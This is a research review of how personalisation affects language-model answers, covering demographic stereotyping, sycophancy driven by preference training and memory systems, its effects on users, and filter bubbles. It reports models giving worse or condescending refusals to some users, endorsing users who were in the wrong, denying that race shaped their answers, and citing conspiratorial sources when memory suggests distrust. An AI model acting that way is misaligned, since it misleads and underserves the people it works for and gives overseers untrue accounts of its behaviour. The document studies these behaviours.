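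The best early evidence that some users get worse answers comes from questions with a correct answer, because a different recommendation is not necessarily a worse one. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or imperfect English. Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. In one refusal, it said the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, which points to stereotyping rather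 than a lack of knowledge. However, a language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these exaggerate the traits they describe.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, found much milder stereotyping in answers to real ChatGPT requests, which it regenerated with different first names for the user. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of the two in ChatGPT's answers varied with the name. GPT-4o judged whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Because some differences arise by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the answers reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 1 in 1,000 on random requests, and the study found no significant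 difference in quality by gender or race.

In the study, open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2 per cent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from their standing instructions. Training after the initial text-prediction stage had reduced the bias by a factor of 3 to 12. The results for race are less certain because the grader agreed less with human raters. Its correlation with them was 0.86 for gender but 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names.

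### What newer tests find

All those models are now old, but OpenAI still runs the name test. According to its safety report on GPT-5.6, the current version uses more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better. This suggests that harmful stereotyping by name remains rare in ordinary use, at least for gender.

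The most informative recent study, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), uses real conversations instead of invented biographies. It took more than 34,000 conversations from users who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits, added a question on salary, benefits, law, medicine or politics to the end of each, and compared three open models' answers. Many differences between groups were statistically significant but tiny. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the models answered at most 2.5 questions out of 50 differently.

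One reason is that the models could barely infer users' demographic traits from their conversations. Even Kimi K2.6, a larger model, did no better than always guessing the most common group for five of the seven traits it tried to infer from the PRISM conversations. An ordinary conversation therefore seems to trigger demographic stereotypes far less than an explicit label does.

Yet the same question got very different answers from one conversation to another, with recommended salaries up to $20,000 apart. The subject of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the answer. Users who had discussed luxury travel were told to ask for more money, and users who had discussed budgets or looking for work were told to ask for less. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A person's holiday plans have almost no bearing on what a press officer in Washington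 should earn, so this comes close to stereotyping by interest instead of by race or age. It also affects demographic groups indirectly. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the models for a single number or a yes or no, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the question they added was unrelated to the conversation before it. A full answer from a leading assistant might depend less on unrelated earlier conversation. But an assistant with memory regularly brings old conversations into new ones, and telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

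### A dialect, a name and no stated preference

A user who writes in African American English might ask for Chicago neighbourhoods below a certain rent and close to public transport, without mentioning race. An assistant that then favours mostly Black neighbourhoods has guessed from the dialect that the user is Black, and from the user's presumed race that they want Black neighbours. Either guess may be wrong. The second is also more serious than a poor restaurant recommendation, because banks and agencies in the United States long denied minorities housing outside certain districts.

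Ignoring a user's dialect doesn't make the answer neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues found that requests with no sign of race got recommendations close to those for White users, so other users had to reveal more to get answers that fitted them. Pooled preference models may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues in which such models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on text in African American Language and often scored it lower.

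The best answer to the Chicago question uses what the user said about rent and transport, and asks whether anything about the community matters to them. By the test in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting*, any further shift in the answer would be bias, because the user did not ask for it and answering the question does not require it. Similarly, an assistant can greet a user as Lakisha without treating her name as evidence of where she wants to live.

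Experiments disagree on which way a user's dialect shifts a model's answers. Haq and Saldías had two small open models complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user claimed to be Black, the models refused more often and their answers were further from the original text. When the instruction imitated African American English or Singlish (the English of Singapore) without any claim about identity, the models refused less often than with standard English and their answers were slightly closer to the original, though more negative on sensitive subjects. The experiment used one fixed sentence for each dialect, and the African American one began with "Yo", so the models may have been reacting partly to informality. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which reviews the wider evidence, similarly notes that both the size and the direction of measured bias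 can change when experimenters use names instead of explicit labels, so a system that passes a test based on names could still fail one based on dialect.

### Whether users can see the cause

Asking an assistant whether race influenced its recommendations is unlikely to produce a reliable answer. Kantharuban and colleagues put this question to models after requesting recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, the models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o did not acknowledge an influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 15.9 per cent Black, compared with 12.5 per cent for requests with no sign of race. The difference is modest, but it should not exist if the denials were accurate.

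Some models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could make the cause easier to find. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that, in programming tasks, references to the user's nationality appeared 21.6 percentage points less often in the final responses than in the reasoning, so someone who reads only the response would miss many of them. A mention in the reasoning does not prove that nationality changed the code. Effects of topic are even harder to spot. A user who finds a note about a luxury cruise among an assistant's saved notes may have no reason to connect it with advice about pay.

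### Training for the people a model predicts worst

Engineers can try to protect atypical users during training. The meta reward modelling of Cai and colleagues, described in the previous section, multiplies each user's prediction error L by

σ((L − τ) / γ),

where τ is a threshold, set so that half the users in each training batch lie above it, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes there. With γ at 0.5, a user whose error is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The program doesn't need to know anyone's race or age. For the same reason, it can't reveal whether the badly predicted users have a dialect or a nationality in common.

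The gain of less than one point for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users did not lower average accuracy. Learning good starting weights helped the same tenth more, with a gain of 1.8 points. When Cai and colleagues concentrated on only the hardest tenth of users in each batch, accuracy fell overall and even for the hardest users.

Chance alone could produce accuracy as low as the 38 per cent reported for that tenth. If a model predicted every user equally well, with 65 per cent accuracy, and each user supplied ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37 per cent. The PRISM figure alone therefore can't show that a distinct class of badly served people exists, and training harder on users who look difficult would partly mean training on noise. The Reddit summaries are better evidence, because each worker supplied well over a thousand test comparisons and luck hardly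 matters. Accuracy also dropped sharply for the worst-predicted workers, so some people do seem harder to predict, although the worst tenth of the 40 workers is only four people.

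## What people choose and what serves them

The accuracy figures in the last two sections measure how often a model correctly predicts which answer a person will pick. A model could predict every choice correctly and still advise some users badly, because people don't always pick the answer that serves them best.

### Four senses of "preference"

Suppose a woman who has lost her job plans to put her £40,000 redundancy pay into a café. Last week she uploaded the lease to her assistant for help with another question. She hasn't noticed that the lease makes her personally liable for ten years' rent if the café closes. Now she writes, "I sign on Friday. Please don't list the risks. I just need some encouragement."

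If she saw two replies side by side, one cheering her on and one pointing out the clause, her immediate choice might well be the first. Her stated wish is for encouragement without a list of risks, though she may also have stated conflicting wishes, such as a standing instruction to warn her before she does anything rash with money. Her informed choice is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts, and a person who knew about the clause would probably want to discuss it before Friday. Her interest is whatever would make her life go better. Some philosophers think a person's interest is just what that person would want if fully informed. Others think the two can differ, since she might read the clause, understand it, sign anyway and be ruined.

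Preference models learn the immediate choice, because raters compare answers just after reading them, before anyone has acted on the advice. If the cheering reply wins most comparisons, it gets the higher score, whatever later happens to the people who follow it. Immediate choices are still some evidence of the other three, because raters will often mark an answer down for a mistake or a missing warning, but only if they notice it.

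PRISM, the dataset behind several of the earlier results, records both stated wishes and immediate choices. Participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then rated answers to their opening message from up to four models, on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 of these people for the PRISM-X experiment, and 92 per cent agreed that their old statement still described what they wanted.

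Their judgements of particular models were less consistent. Participants ranked four models and scored them out of 100 in the same sitting, but the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A system that learns from engagement would therefore often identify a different favourite from one that learns from ratings.

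### Encouragement and sycophancy

Agreement or flattery is sycophantic only where accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, makes the same distinction and notes that a model should affirm a correct claim and respect a genuine taste. A model can also flatter a user by contradicting them. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user says, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that they did what was right for them. Memory makes another kind of sycophancy possible, in which the user refers to something they supposedly said before and the assistant goes along with it despite having no record of it. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes this kind in its tests.

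The woman with the café is a harder case because she asked for encouragement. An assistant that only cheers her on does what she asked, but it also leaves her believing that she knows what she is signing, even though it has the lease. By the definition above, this is sycophantic. If she had already taken legal advice and understood the clause, the same reply would be acceptable, since the risk is hers to take and she asked for support in taking it. The difference is whether she would still want only encouragement if she knew what the assistant knows. Here, a good reply could praise the plan's strengths, tell her about the clause without listing other risks, suggest that a solicitor read the lease before Friday, and leave the decision to her.

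A reply can be as warm as the user likes. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how far they swayed people's judgement of their own conduct. However, whether the reply endorsed the user's actions had a large effect.

However, training a model to be warm can also train it to endorse users' views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for an automated judge, each rewarding an attractive quality such as empathy. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such schemes and on 20 that rewarded the opposite qualities. Those trained on the attractive qualities agreed inappropriately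 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it, but it was in the same direction for all 20.

### Four assistants compared blind

PRISM-X tested personalised models on the people whose ratings had helped to train them. The 530 participants came from 52 countries, and each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

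- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct;
- the same model after further training (fine-tuning) on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings;
- the same model fine-tuned with P-DPO, so that it had a learned embedding for each participant;
- a generic model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

For the last of these, Kirk and colleagues varied the size of the model and the description of the person. The description gave either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a GPT-4o summary of the person's earlier statements and ratings. Participants had four rounds of conversation: one each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw replies from four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and scored them, and said what they would pay for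 each.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Score out of 100, against generic | Weekly price, against generic | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters* |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters* |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

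*Average for the two fine-tuned models together.

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but three quarters of the improvement in scores came with pooled training. The personalised model scored 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one, a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When participants' first choice was one of the two fine-tuned models, they picked the personalised one 53 per cent of the time. The gap in first choices narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and after their conversations participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised model top. Tailoring to the individual therefore seems to help a little.

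Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been adapting to people indirectly. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, a model can learn that link without knowing who is asking.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from steering six models towards the estimated tastes of particular users. For the intended user, the steered answers beat unsteered ones by 0.96 to 1.3, where 1 means about a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. For the average user, the steered answers were about as good as the unsteered ones or slightly worse, so the gain did not come from better writing in general. However, the scores came from estimates of users' tastes, whereas PRISM-X asked people directly. The scores therefore show that a model can match those estimates, not that users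 would prefer the answers.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about memory in ChatGPT or Gemini, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not try to optimise the prompts. They say that prompting probably works better with leading models. Much of the penalty also came from the small models' shorter answers.

PRISM-X also casts doubt on tests that use simulated users. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details and own statements. Across all participants, the simulation reproduced the broad ranking of the four models. But when GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40.1 per cent of the time. When it held the conversations itself, it did so 32.3 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The order in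 which the models were listed also heavily influenced its choices in these trials. It ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9 per cent of them and the model listed last as the best in 7.2 per cent.

A simulation like this can show which model people prefer on average, but not whether a method has captured one person's taste. The earlier PRISM result for P-DPO, in which GPT-4o stood in for 20 participants, has this weakness. More elaborate simulations may do better.

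### What the fine-tuned models did differently

Participants preferred longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that they would choose it by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model's advantage over the generic one shrank less than the pooled model's and remained significant. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit of personalised training.

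The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which means giving concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a participant rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking.

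Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much each trait mattered. Participants scored the fine-tuned models about 7 points above the other two on average. If the associations are causal, greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 of those points, greater sycophancy for 1.1 and greater relationship-seeking for 0.7.

PRISM-X supports the general worry that a model trained on people's immediate choices will learn whatever behaviour gets chosen. It doesn't show that tailoring a model to individuals makes it sycophantic, because Kirk and colleagues measured the increase across both preference-trained models together, and one of them had no information about the individual user.

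Even this worry needs qualifying, because people do not favour agreement everywhere. For three other collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Raters often favoured agreement where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the results depended on who was rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement was stronger when the user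 seemed closed to disagreement, as the woman with the café does.

Some sycophancy also comes from an earlier stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but every model that had gone through further training showed this behaviour.

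Participants in PRISM-X also rated six ways of personalising an assistant. Active methods, in which users state their preferences or rate answers, had an average acceptability of 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits, averaged 52.5. Chat history fell in the middle because people found it useful but felt that it reduced their autonomy. Acceptability did not guarantee safety from flattery, since rating answers was among the most acceptable methods and also produced the data that made the models more sycophantic.

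### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

To find out whether personalisation itself increases sycophancy, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only what it has been told about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

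The models gave such answers between 30 and 73 per cent of the time when they had no information about the user. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student's conversations, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. For the first three models, the students' full conversations had a much smaller effect than the profiles. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more effect than the information in it.

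Conversations unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, raising their rate of agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. Part of the apparent effect of personalisation may therefore come from having any long text in the prompt.

Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models adopt a user's viewpoint, which they call perspective sycophancy. Two of the models explained political topics with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their views. The conversations made no significant difference on average. But ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had made no inference. Calling this sycophancy assumes that the explanations matched the students' views too closely, which may not be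 true of a short explanation of tax policy that happens to suit the reader.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled better for the effect of unrelated text. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model, each in the voice of one of 953 invented people. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The effect therefore depended on the profile fitting the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Because the researchers designed the messages to draw inappropriate agreement, these figures measure how susceptible the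 models are, not how often ordinary users get such answers.

How an assistant stores its memories can matter more than whether it has any. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a model a related question with a correct answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the misconception suggested. On questions about moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7 per cent of the time when given the whole earlier conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from conversations, the rates were 41.2, 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. On science and medicine questions, the rates stayed below 4 per cent.

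The notes mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's correction. Mem0 had the highest rate, which was almost the same whether or not the assistant had pushed back in the original conversation. But if the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. A memory system might store "believes the café will pay for itself within a year" and omit the assistant's explanation of why that was unlikely.

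Together, the studies give good evidence that information about the user can increase sycophancy. The increase varies too much between models and storage methods to be summarised in a single figure.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not.

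In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

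Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were more willing to come back for advice. Their immediate choice plausibly conflicted with their interests, at least if apologising would have been good for them. A preference model trained on their ratings would have learned to favour replies that endorsed their behaviour.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, without a neutral reply or a group that got no advice, so they can't show whether sycophantic advice leaves people worse off than no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that got no advice. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was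 sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

People who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3 per cent had predicted the reverse. People probably converged because even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments they hadn't thought of, and because people who expect flattery discount it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them significantly further apart than no chat at all.

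The two studies are compatible. A few facts can change a person's mind about how to split an investment, while a quarrel with a friend involves the person's view of themselves, and Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The studies also tested different ranges of sycophancy, and people seem to like some validation but not an unlimited amount. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred endorsement to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

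Neither study used a profile or past conversations to personalise the sycophancy. The evidence that a profile makes models more sycophantic therefore comes from separate experiments from the evidence that sycophancy affects people, and the combined effect is still an inference.

### Personalisation without the flattery

Developers can reply that none of this is a reason to give up personalisation, because they can reduce sycophancy through separate training. Differences between models give this view some support. The same profiles that made GPT-4o Mini much more sycophantic hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6, and Jain and colleagues found no significant increase in GPT-5.1. But a model that ignored the profile would get the same result, so a test also has to measure whether the model still makes good use of what it knows about the user.

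Bensal and colleagues measured both sycophancy and recall after replacing Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent, and accuracy on a separate test of remembering past conversations rose from 73.6 to 75.7 per cent. Warning the model that its memories might contain misconceptions worked less well, reducing sycophancy to 26.5 per cent and recall to 72.6 per cent. The summaries cannot reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over months of use. Still, the result shows that much of the sycophancy came from the design of the notes.

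*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions, where a user's history can bias a model towards a false answer. The paper's method, which adjusts the model's internal processing as it writes, substantially improved factual accuracy and kept the benefits of personalisation.

Neither fix changes the model's training, so they support a somewhat different claim from the one in the reply. There is little direct evidence on training. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with marking schemes, those that put less emphasis on qualities like supportiveness reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with a neutral scheme. The model they trained was also small and had no user profile. A proper test would train a personalised model to be less sycophantic, then ask its own users to compare it blind with the original, as in PRISM-X.

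The PRISM-X ratings suggest that such a model could remain popular. Each point of specificity counted for more than twice as much in the ratings as each point of sycophancy, so a model that became one point less sycophantic could offset that by becoming about half a point more specific. Knowing about the user should help a model give more specific answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest leaving the profile out when a request calls for factual correction or disagreement. This would remove one source of pressure to agree, but the assistant could also lose information it needs to spot a problem. In the café example, the assistant can warn the woman about the liability clause only because it remembers her lease.

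## Filter bubbles when the text is written for one reader

In the café example, the assistant used what it remembered about the woman to tell her something she had missed. An assistant can also use a profile to leave things out. A filter bubble forms when a system narrows what a person sees by selecting or writing material to fit that person. According to *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), the writer Eli Pariser coined the term and popularised it in a 2011 book. He worried that search engines, recommendation systems and social networks were reducing people's contact with views unlike their own.

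Suppose a town closes its high street to through traffic for six months and publishes the results. Air pollution on the street fell by a fifth and collisions fell from nine to five, but car journeys across town took four minutes longer and shops' takings fell by 6 per cent. Before a public vote on making the closure permanent, two neighbours ask their assistants what the trial showed. The one who owns a shoe shop gets a true account of the takings and delays, while the one whose son has asthma gets a true account of the pollution and collisions.

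### Bubbles, echo chambers and one-sided questions

In 2020 the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, a person doesn't hear some relevant views, perhaps only because all their friends think alike. In an echo chamber, a person may hear other views but has learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Supplying the missing facts can end an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect outsiders to lie. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble caused by personalised filtering. The shopkeeper is in one if she would take the pollution figures seriously if she saw them. If she would dismiss them because they came from the council, she is in an echo chamber, and a fuller answer wouldn't help much. Many researchers, including Sharma and colleagues, use "echo chamber" more loosely, for any setting in which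 people meet only views like their own.

A population polarises when its members' opinions move further apart or, in affective polarisation, when they come to dislike the other side more. A filter bubble might cause this but doesn't have to. For example, a cook whose assistant suggests only Italian recipes is in a harmless bubble. People can also disagree without a bubble, and the two neighbours could still quarrel after reading the council's whole report.

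People also narrow their own reading. If the shopkeeper asks, "How badly did the closure hurt shops?" and the assistant answers exactly that question, the narrowing comes from her question rather than from the assistant. Psychologists use the term "selective exposure" for the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's views. Researchers can study it separately from personalisation by giving everyone the same system and observing what they ask.

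### What changes when the system writes the text

A search engine or a news feed chooses among items that already exist. If one hid an article about pollution from the shopkeeper, her neighbour could still send it to her, and a researcher could count how often each of them had seen it. An assistant that writes the answer itself can narrow what she reads within a single text. It can omit the fall in pollution, or mention it in a final clause after three paragraphs on trade. It can also frame the same figure in different ways, by saying either that shops lost 6 per cent of their takings or that they kept 94 per cent.

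The neighbours also have no shared item to compare. They could show each other their answers, but each text had only one reader, so neither neighbour can name an article that the other missed. On politics, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) contrasts conventional sources, which distribute the same content to a common audience, with assistants, which tailor an answer to each user, usually in private. A finished answer also gives the reader no sign of what it left out, whereas a page of ten links still shows her the eight she didn't open.

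Written answers can also expose readers to opposing views. Readers can skip uncomfortable links in a list, whereas a summary can put both sides in one paragraph. A reader who wants the opposing case can also get it by typing one sentence. So it isn't obvious in advance whether moving from links to written answers will narrow or widen what people read.

### From a narrower answer to a poorer debate

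The worry that personalised answers will harm public debate depends on those answers leaving out relevant material, and on readers not noticing or not making up for the loss elsewhere. Their beliefs would then become narrower or more one-sided than they would otherwise be. If this happened to enough people, debate would suffer because citizens would no longer argue from the same facts.

For language models, there is good evidence that information about the user changes the content of answers, and some evidence that people fail to notice a slant in their favour. There is very little evidence that personalised answers narrow beliefs, and damage to public debate is still conjecture.

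Research on feeds and recommenders shows why each claim about filter bubbles should be tested separately. A study conducted with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm for some users during the 2020 American election and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Bocconi University. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that imitated YouTube's interface with nearly 9,000 people. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so a slow effect over months or years remains possible.

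The newest large experiment did find an effect on political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on current issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. The University of St.Gallen explains that people kept following accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on. It adds that the experiment found no effect on which party people identified with.

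This result may explain the earlier one. Facebook's users had lived with its algorithm for years before the study, so switching it off could not reveal any effect it had already had on their opinions. However, the shift on X doesn't quite fit the filter-bubble argument, because a bubble should push people further towards their own side, while the average user of X moved in one direction. The experiment shows that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't show that personalisation drives people apart.

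### What a sentence about the user does to an answer

Most research on language models has measured outputs. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told GPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it about presidential candidates, senators and news outlets, 100 times for each combination. A program that rates text as positive or negative generally rated the answers more positively when the subject's politics matched the user's. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his two impeachments, while the most negative one, written for a Democrat, included them. These examples show that the model sometimes omitted important facts, but not how often, because Lazovich chose them from the extremes. GPT-3.5 is also now of historical interest.

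Current models still respond to such information, even when it is a single sentence in memory. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 midterm elections and looked at which articles their answers cited. The models could search, but the search always returned the same ten articles for a given question, in shuffled order. Besides the order, only a short memory changed, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", with no instruction about how to use it.

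A note that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect, raising that publisher's chance of being among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. The Claude models cited six or seven of the ten articles even without the note, so it mostly moved the favoured publisher up the order. The GPT models cited only about three, so the note often led them to cite a publisher they would otherwise have left out. For GPT-6 Luna, a right-leaning publisher was among the first three sources in 8 per cent of answers without the note and 58 per cent when the note named it.

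A reader who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited. It is harder to judge whether a reader's political label should affect the sources, and these labels had a smaller effect. A note saying the user was a Republican shifted the first three sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note saying the user was a Democrat had no significant effect compared with no note, perhaps because the sources already leaned left. Notes giving an occupation common among supporters of one party also had no significant effect, so the models did not appear to infer the user's politics from their job.

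The most worrying result came from a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. One of the ten articles for each question contained a false or conspiratorial claim. Claude Opus 5.5 cited that article in 54 per cent of its answers with this note, compared with 24 per cent without it. The other two Claude models showed no significant change, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Hagar did not measure how the answers used the articles they cited, so some may have cited the false claim to rebut it.

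### Missing options

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured omission directly, using a test they call PRISK. They combined 50 invented people with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as a question about common kinds of side income, and collected models' answers for all of them. From these answers they compiled a list of every distinct option for each question, usually about 20. A language model then judged which options would be useful to each invented person, and human checkers agreed with a sample of its judgements about 84 per cent of the time. The main measure is

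useful-item recall = useful options that the answer mentions / all options useful to that person.

This is fairer than counting options, because an answer isn't penalised for leaving out manual labour when the person can't do it. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with and without a profile of the person (age, job, health, finances, mood and so on), and with and without passages from invented earlier conversations. They also asked people to rate how useful the answers were.

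| What the model received | Useful options mentioned | Usefulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.3% | 4.6 |
| Question and memories | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| Question and profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Question, profile and memories | 39.6% | 4.3 |

Of 20 options that would be useful to someone, the unpersonalised answers mention about 16 and the fully personalised ones about eight. Recall, the share of useful options mentioned, fell for all 13 models, for example from 87.4 to 35.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 78.7 to 50.7 per cent for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The average loss was 41.7 percentage points, which the paper's summary gives as 41.7 per cent, and the relative loss was about half.

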